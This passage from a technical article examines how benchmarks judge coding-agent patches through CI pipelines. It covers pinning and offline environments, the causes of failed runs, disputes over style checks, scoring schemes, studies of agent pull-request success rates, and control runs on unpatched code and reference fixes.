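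These changes did not affect which version of the agent came first, because the winner had solved 100 of 200 tasks and the runner-up 87. They could have reversed the order of two versions that were only one or two tasks apart.

Ding and colleagues found more disagreement when they replayed patches for SWE-Bench Pro. Of 112 patches that the benchmark had officially rejected, nine passed on every replay. The researchers did not determine why.

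### What the remedies fix and what they cost

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Pin actions to a commit and images to a digest | Updates can't change them unnoticed | Later bug fixes and security updates |
| Use a lock file, which lists the exact version of every package | New releases can't change the result | Tests with the newest packages, which users may install |
| Store the finished image | Nobody has to reinstall the software | Agreement with the project's current tools |
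| Block network access | Outages and changed websites have no effect | Tests that need the network, and patches that need other packages |
| Repeat control runs | They expose broken tasks and frequent flakiness | Machine time, and tasks from projects with flaky tests |
| Revalidate on a schedule | Maintainers notice drift early | Comparability, if they change the tasks |

In the date parser's workflow, `actions/checkout@v6` refers to a label that GitHub can move to a newer release, while a full commit identifier would always refer to the same code. On hosted runners, a project can pin only the operating system release, such as `ubuntu-24.04`, and GitHub continues to update the software installed on it. *Automation and Reuse Practices in GitHub Actions Workflows* (Onsori Delicheh et al., 2026), a survey of 419 people who work with workflows, found that developers already struggle with action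 versions and outdated actions. Pinning what the project left open makes a benchmark's results easier to repeat, but the benchmark then no longer runs quite the same pipeline as the developers.

A stored image differs more from the project's current pipeline as time passes. For example, a benchmark might have saved the date parser's environment with Python 3.12, while the developers have since moved to 3.14. A patch that imports a module removed in Python 3.13 would pass in the image but fail in the project today. A patch that uses a feature new in 3.14 would fail in the image, although the developers would now accept it. The image is still the right place to test whether a patch would have worked when the bug was new.

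Saving the packages inside the image is effective and takes little extra space. When Zhu and Rubio-González did this for 1,700 BugSwarm bugs, the images grew by an average of 5%. After eight months, 85% of the bugs were still reproducible. The figure was 97% among the 1,257 that also worked without a network. That group has an advantage because the researchers had already excluded 443 bugs that failed offline, some because their tests need the internet.

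Blocking the network can also make correct patches fail. Ding and colleagues studied 11 Go tasks in which the reference fix had changed the project's packages. They built an offline store containing only the packages the reference fix needs. The reference fix passed on all 11 tasks, but 6 of 15 other patches that the benchmark had accepted now failed. In one task, three models had each added a package for comparing version numbers, in a version missing from the store. All six patches passed again once the researchers supplied the missing packages.

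These tasks were chosen to expose the problem, so 6 in 15 is not a typical rate. In a broader sample, none of 59 accepted Go patches was rejected because the network was blocked, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. A builder who wants an offline benchmark should therefore test it with several different correct patches. Another option is to download each patch's packages first and then cut the connection. The download needs to exclude later releases of the project itself, because they could contain the fix.

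Control runs need clear rules before they start. In a follow-up experiment by Ding and colleagues, the reference fix for one task crashed in one of three control runs. Their plan required every control run to pass, so they declared the whole experiment inconclusive. They suggest running the reference fix many times beforehand and removing the tasks where it fails.

Some control runs fail because their time or resource limits are too tight. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents that work on the command line, adjusted the time, processor and memory limits for its tasks in version 4.0 and reports fewer time-outs and errors than in version 3.0.

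Most bug datasets receive no updates after release, according to the survey *From Bugs to Benchmarks* (2025). CI-Repair-Bench is an exception, because its maintainers periodically rerun and repair its tasks. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re warn that benchmarks for agents accumulate instructions that are too prescriptive, tests that are too loose and environments that drift as outside software changes. They audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. Repairing these tasks raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 percentage points but hardly changed their ranking. A benchmark can keep a frozen version for comparing models over time and a maintained version for checking whether patches pass with current tools.

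## What a failed pipeline says about a patch

A patch that fails the pipeline every time may still be correct. GitHub shows the same red cross whether the patch computes a wrong date, contains an unused import or was tested while a package server was down. To judge the patch, a reader has to find the step that failed and work out why.

### Five reasons for a red result

The log lines below could all come from the date parser's pipeline.

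| Cause | Log | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong behaviour | `FAILED test_leap_day - ValueError: invalid date: 2024-02-29` | The parser still rejects a valid date |
| Broken build | `error: package directory 'src/dateparser/calendars' does not exist` | The patch lists a new folder in the project's settings but doesn't include it |
| Breach of convention | ``parse.py:3:8: F401 `calendar` imported but unused`` | The code works, but the linter forbids unused imports |
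| Earlier failure | `locale.py:88: error: Incompatible return value type` | The type checker reports the same error without the patch |
| Infrastructure fault | `ERROR: Could not install packages: Read timed out` | The package server did not respond |

Only the first line is direct evidence that the patch doesn't do what it should, and only if the test is right. METR (2026) also had maintainers review 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of these issues. A failed test is therefore good evidence on that benchmark, where people had already removed many tasks with unfair tests. The sample is small, though, so the true share of issues where the tests reject a valid patch could be close to 20%. Tests in other benchmarks may reject valid patches more often because, as OpenAI points out, developers write the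 tests in a pull request to check one specific change.

A broken build makes the patch unusable as it stands, but it leaves the change to the parser untested.

The log alone is often not enough to identify why a pipeline failed. `ModuleNotFoundError` can mean that the patch uses a package without declaring it, or that the container lacks a package the project has always needed. Even a compilation error can result from an infrastructure fault. Ge and Zhang read 25 flaky compilation failures and found that the most common causes were interrupted downloads and corrupted caches. The location of an error can also be misleading. If a patch changes what a function returns, the type checker may report the error in another file that calls the function.

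Even a correct patch can fail if a benchmark takes its starting code from a period when the pipeline was already failing. Such failures are common enough to matter. In *Stuck on Red?*, Talebzadeh Bardsiri, Mens and colleagues (2026) examined 30.9 million workflow runs on projects' main branches, excluding pull requests. About 10% of the runs failed, and three quarters of those failures immediately followed another failure of the same workflow. About 6% of workflows failed on every run.

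In a third of the series of failures, the first failing run used the same commit as the last successful one, so nobody had changed the code in between. The team read the logs of 100 series and attributed 42 to the project itself, such as its tests, and 45 to the workflow or its infrastructure. They could not classify the other 13. Many of the infrastructure failures came from workflows that do chores such as sorting bug reports. Workflows that build or test code failed mostly because of the project, so a benchmark that keeps only these workflows should have a smaller share of infrastructure faults.

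### The dispute over style checks

One side of this dispute holds that a patch the project can't merge has failed the real task. SwingArena's builders take this view, and style and security rules account for 24 of the 100 failures they examined. Inconsistent formatting can also prevent a merge. *RSE of a Quantum Transport Code and its Effects* (2026) describes a team that developed code for graphics processors in a separate copy of the program DFTB+. The team tried to merge the copy back after several months but failed because the two versions' formatting differed too much.

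METR's *Research Update* (2025) supports the strict view with a small experiment. Reviewers examined 15 patches that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written for two large open-source projects. Four passed the developers' tests, but three of these had linting, formatting or type errors, and none of the 15 was ready to merge. METR estimated that the four passing patches would need another 26 minutes of work each, on average. They also lacked adequate tests, and three lacked proper documentation, so formatting probably accounts for only a small part of that time.

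The other side replies that an error that one command can fix should not count against a model as much as a wrong algorithm. Even the paper about the failed merge recommends automatic formatters, because they "literally work at the push of a button". When METR ranked the maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches, it put code quality below broken functionality and damage to other code. *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark for documentation written by agents, reserves its highest priority for defects that would block a patch on their own and excludes stylistic preferences from that group.

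How to judge a formatting failure depends largely on whether the model could have run the formatter. SwingArena's models write their edits without running any code, so their formatting failures measure how well a model can lay out code unaided. A coding agent with a command line can find the formatting command in the workflow file and run it before submitting. If it leaves the error in, it has skipped a check that any contributor could have made. Since most coding agents now have a command line, being strict about formatting failures is more reasonable than it was in 2024.

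"Style" also covers checks of very different value. A formatter changes only the layout. An unused variable reported by a linter may be left over from a half-finished fix, and a type error may be a bug that no test covers. A benchmark that drops all three checks because formatting is trivial also loses the useful warnings from the linter and type checker.

### How the rule can change the ranking

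Suppose the date parser's developers make their formatting check compulsory, and two models write 100 patches each. Model A's patches are more often correct, but it is careless about style:

- Model A writes 60 patches that behave correctly. Of these, 35 pass every check, 20 fail only the formatting check and 5 fail only because of an unused import.
- Model B writes 50 patches that behave correctly. Of these, 45 pass every check, 2 fail only the formatting check and 3 fail only because of an unused import.

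| Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Run the whole pipeline | 35 | 45 |
| Run the formatter on each patch, then the whole pipeline | 55 | 47 |
| Leave out the formatter and linter | 60 | 50 |

Model B leads Model A by ten points under the first rule and trails it by ten under the last. Just running the formatter first puts Model A ahead, even though the formatter doesn't remove unused imports.

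The first row is the better guide for a company that wants to merge patches automatically, unless its own system formats every patch, in which case the second row is better. The benchmark should run the project's own version of the formatter, with the project's settings, and only on the files that the patch changes. A newer version may follow different rules and introduce formatting errors.

### Failures hidden behind the first one

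Because a job normally stops at its first failed step, a log may show only one of several problems. Imagine two patches to the date parser that both contain an unused import, which the linter catches before the tests start. One fixes the leap-year bug, and the other only rewrites a comment. Both logs end in the same way:

```text
Run ruff check .
parse.py:3:8: F401 `calendar` imported but unused
Error: Process completed with exit code 1.
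```

Without the import, the first patch would pass and the second would fail the test for 29 February 2024. As submitted, both score zero, and a reader can't tell from the logs which fix is nearly finished and which is useless.

The same happens when the task is to repair a pipeline, where fixing two of three problems scores no better than fixing none. Muna and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores partial fixes. Their failed runs averaged about 1.6 problems each, so this probably affects many tasks. Having several problems also makes a task harder, because the logs usually show the model only the first failing step.

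The order of the steps determines how many results a failure hides. *RSE of a Quantum Transport Code and its Effects* recommends checking the formatting first, because this is fast and needs little computing power. That order saves developers time, but in a benchmark one misplaced space can hide the results of every other check. Some steps have to come first anyway. *PhantomRun* (2026) notes that a compilation error prevents any later tests that need a finished build.

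When a failure hides other results, a benchmark can recover most of them with a second run, using a modified copy of the project's workflow that continues after a failed step, lets every job in the matrix finish and records each exit code. The original workflow still supplies the official verdict. If the build fails, the benchmark should record the tests that depend on it as "not run", because counting them as failures would penalize the patch many times for one mistake.

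### Three ways to score a patch

Most benchmarks use all-or-nothing scoring, in which a patch succeeds only if every required check passes. This matches how projects make decisions, since a project has to accept or reject the whole patch. But it also means that a misspelled comment and a broken parser count as equal failures.

A benchmark can instead report the fraction of checks that pass, weighting each equally, as in Xu and colleagues' formula for SwingArena's submitter pass rate.

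Weighting every check equally produces strange results. Suppose the date parser's pipeline has a spelling check and a suite of 412 tests, one of which covers 29 February 2024. The table shows how three patches would score, depending on whether the benchmark counts each test as a check or the whole suite as one check.

| Patch | All-or-nothing | Fraction, counting each test | Fraction, counting the suite once | By category |
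|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes the parser | 1 | 100% | 100% | Tests pass, spelling passes |
| Fixes the parser but misspells a word | 0 | 99.8% | 50% | Tests pass, spelling fails |
| Changes nothing | 0 | 99.8% | 50% | Tests fail, spelling passes |

A working fix with a spelling mistake gets the same score as a patch that changes nothing, under both ways of counting. If the benchmark counts each test, the empty patch scores 99.8%. Running the same tests in twelve matrix jobs distorts the fraction further, because one faulty line can then fail twelve checks.

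Weights could correct some of this, but someone would have to decide how many spelling mistakes equal one wrong date. Reporting results by category avoids that decision and shows where a model is weak. For example, Muna and colleagues found that models repaired formatting errors far more often than installation errors. But readers then have to compare several numbers instead of one, and a failure in an early category can leave later categories without results.

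Two recent benchmarks combine these approaches. In the test-writing tasks of *SWE Atlas* (2026), a language model judges each submission against a list of criteria. Only the criteria about whether the new tests cover the gaps affect the score, and the benchmark reports the criteria about local conventions separately. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) also separates function from quality. A language model rates a patch's clarity, design and fit with the repository from 0 to 2, where 0 means a problem serious enough to block a merge.

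The most useful report for a CI benchmark would give the all-or-nothing score as the main result and the failures in each category beside it. Readers who think formatting shouldn't count could then see how much formatting failures affected the ranking.

### What 61,837 workflow runs say about coding agents

Pipeline results from real projects need the same care. *Reliability of AI Bots Footprints in GitHub Actions CI/CD Workflows* (Shah, Habib and colleagues, 2026) analysed 61,837 runs triggered by pull requests from five coding agents in public repositories. The table shows its success rates beside those in *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, which drew on the same collection of pull requests, AIDev. The last column covers only pull requests that did not change the workflows.

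| Agent | Runs in Shah and colleagues | Successful runs | Successful runs in *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 180 | 94.4% | 64.1% |
| Copilot | 14,179 | 93.3% | 68.8% |
| Devin | 43,852 | 77.4% | 81.3% |
| Cursor | 3,031 | 72.4% | 79.1% |
| Claude | 37 | 64.9% | 72.4% |

The two studies rank the agents in nearly opposite order, with Codex first in one and last in the other. Claude's rate in the first study is based on 37 runs, so even if the runs were independent, the true rate could be from about 49% to 78%.

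The two studies chose their runs differently, which probably explains much of their disagreement. Shah and colleagues kept only runs that the agent had triggered, which left 180 for Codex. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) reports that AIDev contains 21,799 Codex pull requests. Most of these probably came from users' own accounts, so the filter excluded their runs. Shah and colleagues also dropped about 9,400 runs that had neither succeeded nor failed, whereas the other study appears to count cancelled runs as unsuccessful.

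Neither set of rates shows why the runs failed. Shah and colleagues sorted the pull requests with failed runs into 13 categories by title, which describes what the agent was trying to do. Bug fixes were the largest category, at 17.6%, but the paper doesn't give their share among pull requests that passed, so this doesn't show that bug fixes fail more often than other work. A bug fix's run can also fail for a reason unrelated to the patch, such as a package server being down.

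Repositories with more agent pull requests had lower success rates (a rank correlation of −0.34). Shah and colleagues suggest that agent activity may make the pipelines less reliable. But busy projects may have more checks, or pipelines that were already failing. Comparing the agents' runs with human pull requests in the same repositories over the same weeks would help separate these explanations.

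Reading individual pull requests gives better evidence of why they go unmerged. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examined bug fixes that projects had closed without merging, and attributed 50 of 91 by Codex to failed tests and 27 of 50 by Devin to inactivity. Ehsani and colleagues classified 562 rejected pull requests from all five agents. A failed build or test was the main reason for 99 of them, while 228 had received no meaningful human attention. They also found that each additional failed check was associated with about 15% lower odds of merging.

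Even these studies don't separate all five causes of a red result. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), for example, puts failed tests and infrastructure problems into a single category called "CI failure".

### Control runs

A benchmark can separate many of these causes by also running the pipeline on two controls, the unpatched code and the reference fix. It should run them with the same setup and on the same day as the model's patch, then compare the results check by check.

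| Unpatched code | Reference fix | Likely meaning of the patch's failure |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | The patch broke something, or the check is flaky |
| Fails | Passes | The patch did not fix a problem that the reference fix does |
| Fails | Fails | The failure was there before, or the setup is faulty |
| Passes | Fails | The check is flaky, or it conflicts with the reference fix |

Only failures in the first two rows can count against the patch. In the other two, the developers' own fix would have failed the check, so the benchmark should leave out the check or repair the task. The controls also need to continue after a failed step. Otherwise an old linting error could stop all three runs before the tests, and comparing them would provide no evidence about the parser.

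The date of the control run matters because the benchmark may have tested the reference fix months earlier. Suppose a linter release on Monday adds a rule that `locale.py` breaks, and no patch touches that file. On Tuesday, every model's patch fails. Because the old control run passed, the patches appear to be at fault. A control run on Tuesday would fail with the same message, showing that the new rule caused the failures.

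A brief network fault can still affect the patch's run but neither control, so a run that fails as in the first row should be repeated. In the study by Talebzadeh Bardsiri and colleagues, the next run on the same commit passed 57.7% of the time after a first failure, but only 3.5% of the time after six or more. Their figures include many chores, so the rates for tests may differ, but one or two repeats should expose many of the temporary faults. The benchmark should repeat the controls equally often, because extra attempts for the patch alone would make it easier for a faulty patch to pass.

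Control runs on the unpatched code and the reference fix can't detect a test that is too strict, such as one that requires the reference fix's exact error message. The unpatched code fails this test and the reference fix passes it, as expected, but a correct patch with different wording fails just as a patch that fixes nothing does. Someone has to read the test or try it on a second correct solution to tell the two failures apart.
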